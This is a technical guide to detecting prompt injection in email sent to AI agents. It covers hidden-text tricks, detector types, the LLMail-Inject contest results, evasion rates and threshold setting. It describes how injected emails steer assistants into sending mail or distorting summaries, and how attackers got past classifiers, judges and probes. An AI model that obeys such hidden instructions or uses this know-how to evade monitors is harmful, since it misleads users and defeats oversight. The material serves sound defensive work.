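The four hiding methods that appeared most often in Barracuda's research, according to Infosecurity Magazine, were HTML comments, invisible styling, zero-width characters and Base64. The software can find the first two by separating visible from hidden text. To find the other two, it has to check the characters themselves.

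Senders break up words with invisible characters, such as zero-width characters. Red Hot Cyber also warns of symbols that resemble ordinary letters and of direction controls, which change the order in which text appears. Normalising a message means removing or replacing these characters so that different spellings of the same word match.

Carelessly removing invisible characters or replacing look-alike letters damages legitimate email. Persian uses a zero-width character inside ordinary words, mixed Hebrew and English text may need direction controls, and replacing every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would garble a Russian email. The software should remove invisible characters from the agent's copy only where they have no function in the surrounding script. It should replace look-alike letters only in a separate copy for the detector, which should score both copies. If the software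 can't tell what a run of invisible characters is for, it can remove them from the agent's copy and report them to the detector.

Some senders put Base64 inside the visible text, where the parser won't decode it. A language model may be able to, so the scanner needs the decoded words. O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026) describes Microsoft's filter as normalising encoded segments before it analyses them. Certificates and tracking codes look similar but decode to nothing readable, and a placeholder can usually replace them in the agent's copy.

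The software should verify signatures first and then make all these changes on a copy, because rewriting the original can invalidate a DKIM signature or the sender's own digital signature. Encrypted mail has to be decrypted before it is scanned, so the scanner must run somewhere that has the key. According to *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (2019), neither of the two main encryption standards, OpenPGP and S/MIME, covers messages that are only partly encrypted. It is safest to keep decrypted and unencrypted parts separate, and to withhold any part that the scanner can't read.

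### Old threads, attachments and links

Separating new text from quoted history helps the detector tell a fresh request from one handled months ago. The quoted part still needs scanning, because the agent will read it and the sender can alter or invent it. If the mailbox holds the original message, the software can compare the quotation with it. O365Reports says Microsoft's filter examines quoted and forwarded content, and notes that attackers can spread an instruction across several replies. Mail programs mark quotations in different ways, and people often type answers between the quoted lines, so the separation will sometimes fail. When it does, the scanner should treat the whole message as new.

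The software has to extract text from attachments, using OCR for images and scanned pages. OCR errors can change an amount or miss faint print, so the agent should know which words came from an image. The software also has to identify each file's type correctly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a malicious PDF that reached the wrong scanner in Gmail because the software misidentified its type. If a file's name and contents suggest different types, the scanner can try the readers for both and withhold the file if neither gives a reliable result.

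The scanner may have no way to read a password-protected file. If the email body contains the password, as in Barracuda's October sample, an agent that can open files might unlock a file that the scanner couldn't. The scanner could try that password too, but many honest senders give it separately by phone. The scanner should give a file that stays locked its own verdict, "unreadable". The agent can tell the user that the attachment exists, but it shouldn't be able to open the file until a scanner has read it.

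The software should list each link's visible text beside its real destination without opening the link, because opening it can confirm a subscription, use up a one-time login or reveal to the sender that the address is active. This shows when a bank's name appears over an unrelated domain. Veit, Wiese and colleagues (2025) studied deception about link targets, along with false senders and disguised attachments. A mismatch isn't proof of fraud, though, because newsletters often route links through a tracking company. If a shortened link hides the final destination, the software should record it as "unknown".

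### Sender evidence and long messages

The detector should receive the SPF, DKIM and DMARC results as separate fields, so that text in the message body can't be mistaken for them. An attacker can also write a false result into a header before sending the message. Chen requires software to ignore the proposed ambiguity header if it comes from outside the organisation's own trusted servers, and the same precaution makes sense for authentication results. Missing results should be marked as missing, because there is no evidence for recording a pass or a fail.

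Detectors accept a limited length of text, so a long email has to be scanned in pieces. The pieces should overlap so that an instruction cut off in one appears whole in the next, and each should carry the sender, the subject and a label such as "quoted text" or "attachment". Otherwise the detector may classify a quotation in a security newsletter without the sentence that introduces it. Flagging the whole email whenever one piece looks suspicious catches short attacks but causes more false alarms. If each harmless piece had an independent 2% chance of a false flag, a harmless email in ten pieces would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of being flagged. Pieces of one email aren't independent, so the scanner needs testing on whole messages. Any text left unscanned because of a length limit shouldn't reach the agent.

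### Giving the agent only the fields it needs

A stricter approach withholds the message and gives the agent only a few values from it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a module called ParseData that works this way. Before the model sees a tool's result, ParseData prompts it to specify the expected data, its format and its logical limits. A second prompt then has the model extract only those values. If the task needs a due date, the agent gets a date, and a paragraph of instructions won't fit the format. Since a model does the extraction, it would help to check the format again with ordinary code.

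This works less well for summaries, because a summary needs the body of the email, and the extracted text may still contain the injection. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added CheckTool, which shows the text to a model and checks whether the model calls a tool. If it does, the software either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call.

The defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, using 97 user tasks, three models and three fixed styles of attack. The table gives the results for ParseData followed by CheckTool. The attack success rates are for the strongest of the three attacks.

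| Model | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended | The same, defended | Attack success rate, undefended | The same, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| qwen3-32b | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

Almost no attacks succeeded, but the defended agents also completed far fewer tasks. ParseData alone reduced task completion less. With it, qwen3-32b completed 63.9% of its tasks, and the strongest attack succeeded 2.0% of the time. With a simpler defence, which had the model choose the necessary tools in advance, qwen3-32b completed 72.2% of its tasks, but the same attack succeeded 7.9% of the time. None of the attacks was written to get past the parser, so the near-zero success rates don't show how well it would stop an attacker who knew how it worked.

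CheckTool has a particular weakness with email. Text that only distorts a summary triggers no tool call, so the false amount in Gibney's test could have passed. A manager's honest request to forward an invoice may trigger one, and the module may then delete the request. Yu and colleagues broke their results down by model and attack, not by kind of task, so they did not measure how much worse CheckTool does on summaries. They also acknowledge that an attacker can supply a false value in the correct format. If the user asks the agent to pay a doctor and an injection gives a false address for the doctor, the agent uses the correct tool but pays someone else.

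### One invoice, before and after

In an invented example, a stationery supplier's email arrives when the user has asked an AI agent for a summary of the day's mail. The displayed message shows invoice 4471 for £1,840, due on 30 October, with a link and a locked PDF whose password is in the body. The plain-text version matches, but the HTML also contains a hidden paragraph that gives the amount as £9,400 and tells AI assistants to call the payment overdue.

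| | Before preparation | After preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The £1,840 invoice, the link and the locked PDF | The same |
| Scanner | The plain version only, which looks harmless | The visible text and the hidden paragraph as separate inputs, the link's real destination, the authentication results and a note that the PDF is unreadable |
| Agent | Both amounts in one text, the hidden instruction and the password | The visible text, if the scanner passes the message, with notes that the software removed hidden text and withheld the PDF |

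The original scanner would have missed the injection however good its detector was, because the injection was never in its input. Comparing the two versions of the message reveals the second amount, and rendering the HTML shows that a person can't see it. The supplier's domain passes DMARC and the link leads to the same domain, so neither adds to the suspicion. Normalising the text changes nothing, and the message is short enough to scan in one piece.

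If the user had instead asked the agent to record supplier invoices, ParseData could reduce the visible text to four fields: 4471, 1840.00, GBP and 2026-10-30. The hidden instruction would not fit in any of them. But the fields would be in the correct format even if the supplier never sent the invoice or the visible amount was false, so somebody has to compare them with the purchase order.

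## Choosing a detector for incoming mail

A detector takes the prepared text of a message and returns a score or a label. A builder can choose among written rules, text classifiers, blocklists of known attacks, LLM judges and probes on a model's internal activations. Their cost per message differs by a factor of several hundred. Some also need the user's request, or access to a language model's internals, which an organisation that rents its model doesn't have. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these kinds of detector on attacks that people had written to get past them.

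### Written rules

A rule searches for a fixed pattern, such as wording that tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions, or characters that imitate a model's control tokens. The software scores each email by adding up the rules that match, usually with a weight for each. Rules run almost instantly and show which words caused an alarm. But they match only what their author thought of, so an attacker can often avoid them by rewording, and a request phrased as ordinary work may match nothing.

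Rules can also compare the message with the user's request. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector that includes two such checks. One looks for a message that asks the agent to send mail when the user didn't, and the other looks for a recipient the user never mentioned. On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and other documents, adding the checks raised F1 from 0.183 to 0.732 at a strict threshold. F1 combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low. On an NVIDIA set of attacks against tool-using agents, the same change cut recall from 12.4% to 2.3%, so rules that work on one collection of attacks may not work on another.

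### Text classifiers

The simplest text classifiers count words. For each word or pair of words, the software multiplies its frequency in the message by a measure of its rarity across all messages, a method called TF-IDF. Training gives each of these values a weight, which is positive if the word is more typical of attacks. The score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a word's value, each w its weight, and b a constant. A sum z of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

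A more complex kind of detector uses a small language model such as DeBERTa, which developers fine-tune on examples of attacks and harmless text. The model processes words in context, so it can treat "forward this" differently in a newsletter than in a command. Its last layer reduces the text to one score. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors, most of this kind. Each accepted between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time.

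*Measure Before You Train* (2026) reports that, in a test on 231 personal emails, a word-counting classifier took less than a millisecond per decision, while three hosted language models took between 0.48 and 0.76 seconds. The test involved sorting mail by type and urgency, not finding attacks, but checking one message for injection should involve similar delays.

Text classifiers rarely use the user's request. Of the detectors in Liu's study, only Sheltron could accept it as a separate input. Supplying the request cut Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, from 20.1% to 9.0% at a 1% false positive rate. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it for that.

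### Blocklists that match paraphrases

A plain blocklist stops only exact copies of known attacks. To catch reworded copies, software can convert each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding and measure its distance from the embedding of each blocked sentence. Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Setting the distance limit for blocking is difficult because some sentences have many harmless near neighbours, so one limit doesn't suit them all.

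Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a separate limit for each sentence, in a method they call a conformal blocklist.

1. A language model writes k paraphrases of the blocked sentence.
2. The software measures the distance from the sentence to each paraphrase.
3. It sets the limit at one of those distances, chosen so that most of the paraphrases fall within it.
4. It blocks any new sentence whose distance from the original is within the limit.

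(The paper's printed formula for the last step has the inequality the other way round, which would block the sentences least like the attack. This is presumably a slip.)

Suppose the model writes 19 paraphrases and the farthest is at a distance of 0.30. If the software sets the limit there, another paraphrase from the same model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of falling outside it. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who rewrites the attack differently. It also doesn't limit how often harmless sentences fall inside the limit, so a builder should leave ordinary sentences from an attack email off the list. The method doesn't need the user's request or a model's internals. It only has to compute one embedding per sentence and make the comparisons.

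### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the message with a prompt that explains what to look for. The judge in the LLMail-Inject contest worked from a description of the email assistant and its task. It had to analyse each email step by step and then return a label, injection or clean, with its reasons. Liu instead gave two judges the user's request along with one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score came from the first token of the answer:

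s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A judge that returns a score without writing out its reasoning is faster, and the builder can set a threshold on the score. A written explanation is more useful to a person reviewing held mail.

A judge can consider who a request is addressed to and whether it fits the situation, which word patterns capture poorly. It doesn't need access to any model's internals. It can work without the user's request, but then it faces the same ambiguity as the gateway scanner with the signed contract. Each message requires a full model call, and an injection can target the judge itself.

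### Probes on a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a score using the same formula as the word-counting classifier. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) read the activations at the last token before the agent's reply. By then the model has processed the user's request and the retrieved mail together.

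TaskTracker takes two readings. It records the activations after the model has read the user's request, records them again after the model has read the external text as well, and gives the difference to a linear probe:

Δ = h(request + external text) − h(request)

The difference should look like that of other harmless mail if the email is only material for the task, and should show a recognisable shift if the email has introduced a new task. TaskTracker needs the user's request because the first reading depends on it.

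A probe on the agent's own model needs very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe separated attacks from harmless lookalikes with an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.709 for an off-the-shelf text classifier. AUROC, the measure used earlier for PIShield, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. In the same study, an attacker who knew the probe could roughly halve its recall. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

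An organisation whose agent runs on a rented model can still use a probe by passing the same request and email through a separate open-weight model. The LLMail-Inject contest did this, pairing TaskTracker on Microsoft's Phi models with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Running the second model costs extra, and its activations show how the text affects that model, not the agent's model.

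| Detector | Needs the user's request | Needs a model's internals | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Only to compare it with the message | No | Negligible |
| Text classifier | No, and few can use it | No | Under a millisecond for word counts, more for a small language model |
| Blocklist | No | No | One embedding per sentence |
| LLM judge | Optional | No | Roughly half a second to a second |
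| Probe | Yes, as part of the model's input | Yes | Very little on the agent's own model, otherwise a run of a second model |

### The LLMail-Inject contest

The contest drew 370,724 submissions in its first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, and 90,916 in its second, in March and April 2025. Altogether, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Each submission was an email to a simulated assistant that answered questions about a mailbox and could send mail. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant's context, escape detection, and make the assistant call the sending tool with the right recipient and text.

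| Level | The simulated user's request | Mail in the assistant's context | What the attacker had to make it send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the two most recent emails | Two emails, with the attack second | A fixed word to a fixed address |
| 2 | Summarise the ten most recent emails | Ten emails, with the attack in the middle | The same |
| 3 | A question about a project | The ten most relevant emails, so the attack had to be among the search results | The same |
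| 4 | A question about a budget | As in level 3 | A profit forecast from another email |

The organisers combined these levels with five defences and two assistants, one on GPT-4o-mini and one on the open-weight Phi-3-medium, which gave 40 combinations in the first phase. Three of the defences were detectors: an LLM judge, TaskTracker, and Prompt Shield, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft. The fourth, spotlighting, marks the email text with delimiters, replaces the spaces with a random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. The fifth used all four at once.

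The organisers published the retrieval settings, the conditions for success and explanations of how the defences worked. After each attempt, they told participants which conditions it had met. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Participants didn't see the assistant's answers, its system prompt, the exact spotlighting delimiters or the exact name of the sending tool. Few real attackers would get such detailed feedback, so in that respect the contest was a hard test for the defences.

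The organisers kept only levels 1 and 2 for the second phase and strengthened the defences. They updated the text classifier, ran TaskTracker on newer models, and revised the judge's prompt using attacks it had missed. They also added defensive instructions to the system prompt, removed special tokens from the emails, and used the conformal blocklist to stop successful first-phase attacks and paraphrases of them.

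### How many attacks each detector caught

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on every attack that had triggered the sending tool. These attacks had demonstrably influenced an assistant, so their labels were not in doubt.

| Detector | Recall, phase 1 (25,323 attacks) | Recall, phase 2 (3,688 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, version 1 | 0.604 | 0.425 |
| Text classifier, version 2 | 0.678 | 0.487 |
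| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 0.761 | 0.896 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 0.949 | 0.991 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| LLM judge | 0.994 | 0.965 |

The text classifier missed about a third of the first-phase attacks, even in its better version, and more than half of the second-phase attacks. Many of the attacks read like ordinary office mail, which is also full of instructions, so a classifier that relies on wording has little to tell them apart by. The judge did best in the first phase, missing 0.6% of attacks, but it missed 3.5% in the second, where two TaskTracker versions did better. Many of the attacks were aimed at some other defence, so a detector may miss a larger share of attacks written specifically against it.

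Recall measures detection of single attempts. To see how many attempts a persistent attacker would need, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted the submissions each team made in the first phase before it succeeded. The average was 89 against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. The standard deviations (426, 519 and 948) were larger than the averages, so a few teams needed very many attempts and a typical team probably needed far fewer than the average. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty of the harder defences. On level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge.

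A script could easily send 506 emails. But several hundred suspicious messages to one mailbox ought to attract attention, and the sender would usually have to guess why each one failed.

### Evading the detector and steering the agent

In the first phase, the defences flagged about 183,000 submissions, of which 34,000 (19%) triggered the sending tool. Of the roughly 180,000 that escaped detection, only 7,200 (4%) triggered it. The gap was proportionally wider for submissions that also put the correct text in the call, with 21,400 detected and 3,000 undetected. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which disguising an attack from the detector also makes it less likely to work on the assistant.

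The explanation is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Spotlighting never flags a message, so every submission against spotlighting alone counted as undetected. It also works by preventing tool calls, and with Phi-3 and a long context it prevented almost all of them, perhaps because the model couldn't handle the formatting. Some participants also sent harmless emails to see how the defences behaved, and those would have passed the detectors without triggering a tool call. The trade-off still helps a builder, since a detector that attackers can evade may weaken the attacks that get through, although 7,200 undetected submissions did trigger the tool.

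### The same attacks on later models

Abdelnabi and colleagues also sent the collected attacks, unchanged, to models that hadn't been in the contest. No detector screened the attacks first, so the success rates indicate how often an attack could succeed if a scanner missed it.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% |

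Meta trained SecAlign to resist injection, and attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks rely on a few fixed templates, while people wrote the contest attacks by hand and revised them after each failure. The techniques also worked on other tasks. On GPT-4o, 37% of the original attacks worked on a simulated coding agent, and paraphrased versions succeeded 28% of the time at uploading a file and 45% of the time at deleting calendar entries.

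None of the four models is current. In a smaller test on newer models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of the successful techniques. Ninety of them (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. The researchers did not try to improve the attacks that failed, so these rates are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The second phase changed many defences at once, so the results don't show which change helped, though the text classifier's lower recall on the newer attacks suggests that the attacks became harder. Microsoft's classifier is proprietary, so other researchers can check only its recorded outputs. Comparisons between models don't isolate the effect of any one kind of training. The most important limit for a builder is that every attack tried to make the assistant send an email. The contest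 didn't measure distorted summaries, so a detector that does well on it may miss them.

### Why results from one test may not carry over

Liu's October 2026 study tests how well a detector's score on one benchmark predicts its score on another. It covers AgentDojo, BIPIA and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives recall for selected detectors with the threshold set to allow a 1% false positive rate.

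| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Judge on Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge on Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A team that chose a detector by its score on BIPIA, which includes emails, would pick PIGuard and then miss 98% of the AgentDojo attacks. Liu found the likely reason in PIGuard's published training data, which contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These are complete emails, tables and code answers, some with attacks inserted. The data also contains 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. Training on those prompts didn't help PIGuard catch the same attacks inside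 unfamiliar text. It caught 52.1% of the planted attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't.

Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and the benchmarks, and its developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu therefore advises choosing a detector trained on inputs like those it will screen, and checking whether its training data included the benchmark. For an email agent, the inputs to match are whole messages in the form the framework passes on. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 56 attack scenarios and 19 models, likewise found that chat-moderation classifiers did poorly on injections in the material an agent reads.

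Hashmi and colleagues show how a detector can depend on incidental details of a benchmark. In 500 attacks, they replaced three strings specific to LLMail-Inject: the target address, the word the assistant had to send and the name of the tool. Recall fell from 0.824 to 0.554 for a version of their detector that used only text and rules, but only from 0.928 to 0.916 for the version that also compared the message with the user's request.

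The recall of LLM judges also varies with the model, the prompt and the attacks. The contest's judge caught 99.4% of first-phase attacks, while Liu's two caught between 54% and 78% on the agent benchmarks. Liu used small models with one general prompt, whereas the contest's organisers wrote their judge's prompt specifically for the contest's assistant. In the study by Hashmi and colleagues, a judge using the larger GPT-4.1-mini caught 75% of the NVIDIA attacks, while their own detector missed almost all of them.

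The question in a judge's prompt matters as much as the model. Liu's prompt asked about unwanted actions, and the Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of BIPIA's code attacks but only 1% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question. An attack that distorts an email summary resembles the second group. A judge for an email agent should therefore also look for text that tries to shape the answer, although Liu didn't measure whether that works or how many false alarms it adds. Most detectors did even worse on injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task, and only PIGuard caught more than 39% of them.

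Probes can score well for the wrong reason. Kale and Vishwanath used only seven numbers about a conversation, such as its length and the number of tool calls so far, to predict where the injections were in a standard test. The predictions had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, because injections arrived at predictable moments and made the text longer. Probes trained in the usual way flagged many identical moments without an injection. Kale and Vishwanath addressed this by adding harmless versions of the same conversations to the training data, along with harmless text in the attack's formatting. The same data also improved a simple word-counting filter, so anyone training a detector can use the idea.

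### Detecting an injection's presence or its control

An agent can handle a message correctly even when it contains an injection. Gupta and Tembey compared five ways of reading a model's internals to see which detected that an injection was present and which detected that it was controlling the model. They tested 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs on each of two open-weight models, and counted an attack as successful only if the response materially followed it. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B first and Gemma-4-26B-A4B second.

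| Method | What it measures | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Resemblance to injected prompts seen in training | 0.637 / 0.821 | 0.898 / 0.980 |
| J-lens | Attack-related concepts that the model could put into words | 0.753 / 0.519 | 0.850 / 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | A shift of attention away from the user's instruction | 0.949 / 0.887 | 0.691 / 0.636 |
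| Role probe | Resemblance of the external text to a system message inside the model | 0.822 / 0.802 | 0.631 / 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | The model's state just before it replies | 0.873 / 0.855 | 0.812 / 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model easily recognises a blatant injection, which makes the attack easier to detect and the model more likely to refuse it. With a subtler injection, the model shows less sign of recognising it, but its response still changes. Attention Tracker would catch the subtler injection because the model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

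Developers trained the exposure probe to register an injection's presence, but it did better on successful attacks, so the training target alone doesn't explain the difference. Gupta and Tembey also adapted the methods to a common prompt format, tested only two models of similar size, and acknowledge that wording or length could account for part of the pattern. BASIS, another study they cite, supports the distinction more directly. A probe trained to detect injections separated attacks from clean inputs perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on success scored 0.953.

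This appears to conflict with LLMail-Inject, where the detected submissions triggered the tool more often. The two studies used different detectors and attacks, and spotlighting makes the contest's figures harder to interpret, so neither result settles whether detectors in general miss the more dangerous attacks. Builders should measure this directly by reporting recall separately for the test attacks that worked on their own agent.

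Detecting the presence of an injection is more useful than detecting control for deciding whether an email may enter the agent's context. An injection that today's model ignores may work on its replacement, or on a colleague's agent after the user forwards the thread. A control detector helps decide later whether to stop the agent before it acts. It has to run on the agent's own model with the actual request, so it can't work at the gateway. Even a clear internal sign of the attack doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In a study of Qwen3-8B that Gupta and Tembey cite, the model explicitly noted the risk but continued without defensive action in 47% of the turns where a probe had flagged an injection.

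### Combining detectors

The simplest combination flags a message if any of its detectors does. On the first-phase attacks from LLMail-Inject, the text classifier, the judge and two versions of TaskTracker together had a recall of 0.998. The judge reached 0.994 alone and 0.996 with the text classifier, while the other three detectors reached 0.956 without it. Adding detectors also adds false alarms. At the contest's thresholds, the combination flagged 10% of 1,000 real business emails, although no single detector flagged more than 5.7%. In the first phase, 17% of the teams that tried the full set of defences on level 4 with GPT-4o-mini got past it. In the second phase, no submission got past it on that model at either level.

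Running every detector on every message takes a lot of time and compute, so many systems run a fast filter first and send only what it flags to a judge. This saves time but limits recall, because the judge never checks an attack that the filter misses. If the contest's first text classifier had screened mail for the judge, the two together could have caught at most 60.4% of the first-phase attacks, however good the judge was. The filter therefore needs a much lower threshold for flagging mail than it would if it blocked mail by itself.

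Suppose that on the invented day of 10,000 messages and 50 attacks, the filter flags 49 attacks and 10% of the harmless messages, which is 995. The judge then checks 1,044 messages instead of 10,000, and at 0.7 seconds each its running time falls from nearly two hours to about 12 minutes. If the judge detects 47 of the 49 attacks, the filter and judge together have a recall of 94%. A 10% false positive rate would be intolerable in a filter that held mail, but here it only adds computing time.

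Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much second checking probes would require, assuming that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack and that each check takes one second. At the default threshold, an ordinary probe sent a median of 315,000 out of every million outputs to the second check, which would take about 88 hours. A probe trained with the matched harmless cases sent 74,000, which would take about 21 hours. At a stricter threshold, the two probes required about the same amount of checking, but the one trained with matched cases flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the ordinary probe flagged 79%. Most of that gain came from fitting the probe differently, not from the new data. These figures are for the simulated applications on which they had trained the probes.

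A word-counting filter can sometimes do the same job as a probe. Kale and Vishwanath tested both on applications that neither had seen in training. When they set each threshold using the new application's own harmless traffic, the filter flagged 87% of the successful attacks and the probe flagged 74%. When they kept the thresholds from the training applications, the filter flagged 38% and the probe flagged 82%. A team that can collect its own harmless mail to set the threshold may not need a probe.

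In the opposite arrangement, the filter blocks only near-certain attacks and sends everything else to the judge. This keeps the judge's recall but saves little processing, because nearly all mail is harmless and the judge still has to read it. For one person with 200 messages a day, that takes under two and a half minutes of processing, so a lighter first stage hardly matters, though it does for a large organisation.

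Timing also affects the choice. A detector that needs only the message can run when the mail arrives, so the user never waits for it. A judge that compares the message with the user's request can run only when the agent retrieves the message. The delay is noticeable then, though the framework can check several messages at once.

| Situation | First filter | Second check | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
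| One mailbox, or a few hundred messages a day | None, or rules for blatant commands | LLM judge on every message | The total delay is a few minutes a day, and no filter can hide an attack from the judge |
| Heavy traffic, with an agent on a rented model | Text classifier trained on agent inputs, at a low threshold | LLM judge on flagged messages | The filter removes most of the cost if tests on the organisation's own mail show high recall |
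| Heavy traffic, with an agent on a self-hosted model | Probe trained with matched harmless cases | LLM judge on flagged messages | The probe reuses computation that the agent needs anyway |
| An agent that can send or delete mail without approval | Any filter, but only to block near-certain attacks | LLM judge, with the user's request, on everything the agent retrieves | A missed attack can cause harm before anyone sees it |
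| Repeated variants of a known attack | Blocklist that matches paraphrases | The usual detector for everything else | The blocklist is quick to update but doesn't recognise new attacks |
| Mail that may not leave the organisation | Text classifier or probe, run locally | Locally hosted judge, after testing | Small judges missed many attacks in Liu's tests |
| No budget for a judge | Text classifier, with rules that use the user's request | None | Justified only if the agent's tools can do little damage |

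## Setting the threshold and testing the scanner

A detector gives each message a score, and the scanner flags messages that score above a threshold the builder chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless mail. The best threshold depends on how rare attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a detector's published results don't include either figure.

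### Rare attacks and false alarms

If 10 of 100,000 messages are attacks, a scanner with a recall of 99.4%, which the LLM judge achieved on the first-phase attacks in LLMail-Inject, flags 9.94 of them on average. Its precision therefore depends almost entirely on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9.94 | about 1% |
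| 0.1% | about 100 | 9.94 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9.94 | about 50% |

Perfect recall would barely change the first row, because the thousand false alarms would remain. Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says the field still has no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the precision of a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier for prompt injection at several attack rates. It was 89% when one input in ten was an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. LLM judges have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used them to look for hidden manipulation in models' answers and found that precision collapsed when only 5% of the answers contained any.

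Shire and Kim's classifier had an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so F1 does too. The scanner in the first row of the table would have an F1 of 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, but only 0.02 in the illustrative mailbox. A published F1 therefore means little unless readers know the share of attacks in the test set.

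Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is more useful. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, compared detectors at a rate of 0.1%. Their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks and PromptGuard, a prominent earlier model, caught 9.4%, although theirs had the advantage of training on data from the same benchmark. AUROC can't replace this measure, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, therefore assess how well a detector ranks inputs separately from the decisions it makes under a limit on false positives. In their tests, DeBERTa had a slightly higher AUROC than the smaller DistilBERT, but DistilBERT ranked inputs better at false positive rates below 10%.

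Low rates are also hard to verify. A scanner with a true false positive rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none of 300 harmless messages. A test with that result can't rule out a rate near 1%, which produced a thousand false alarms in the example. As a rough guide, when n harmless messages produce no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that a rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

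Even that calculation assumes that the test messages are a random sample of the mail the scanner will receive. Abdelnabi and colleagues used 300 synthetic emails to help calibrate the contest's detectors, and the LLM judge flagged none of the harmless synthetic ones. It then flagged 5% of 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. The Enron emails were much longer and contained forwarded threads, inline replies and ordinary requests to send or forward things.

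### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a message is an attack, C_f the cost of holding a harmless message, and C_m the cost of missing an attack. Holding the message costs C_f if it is harmless, so the average cost is (1 − p)C_f. Letting it through costs C_m if it is an attack, so the average cost is pC_m. Holding is cheaper when pC_m is greater than (1 − p)C_f, which rearranges to

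p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

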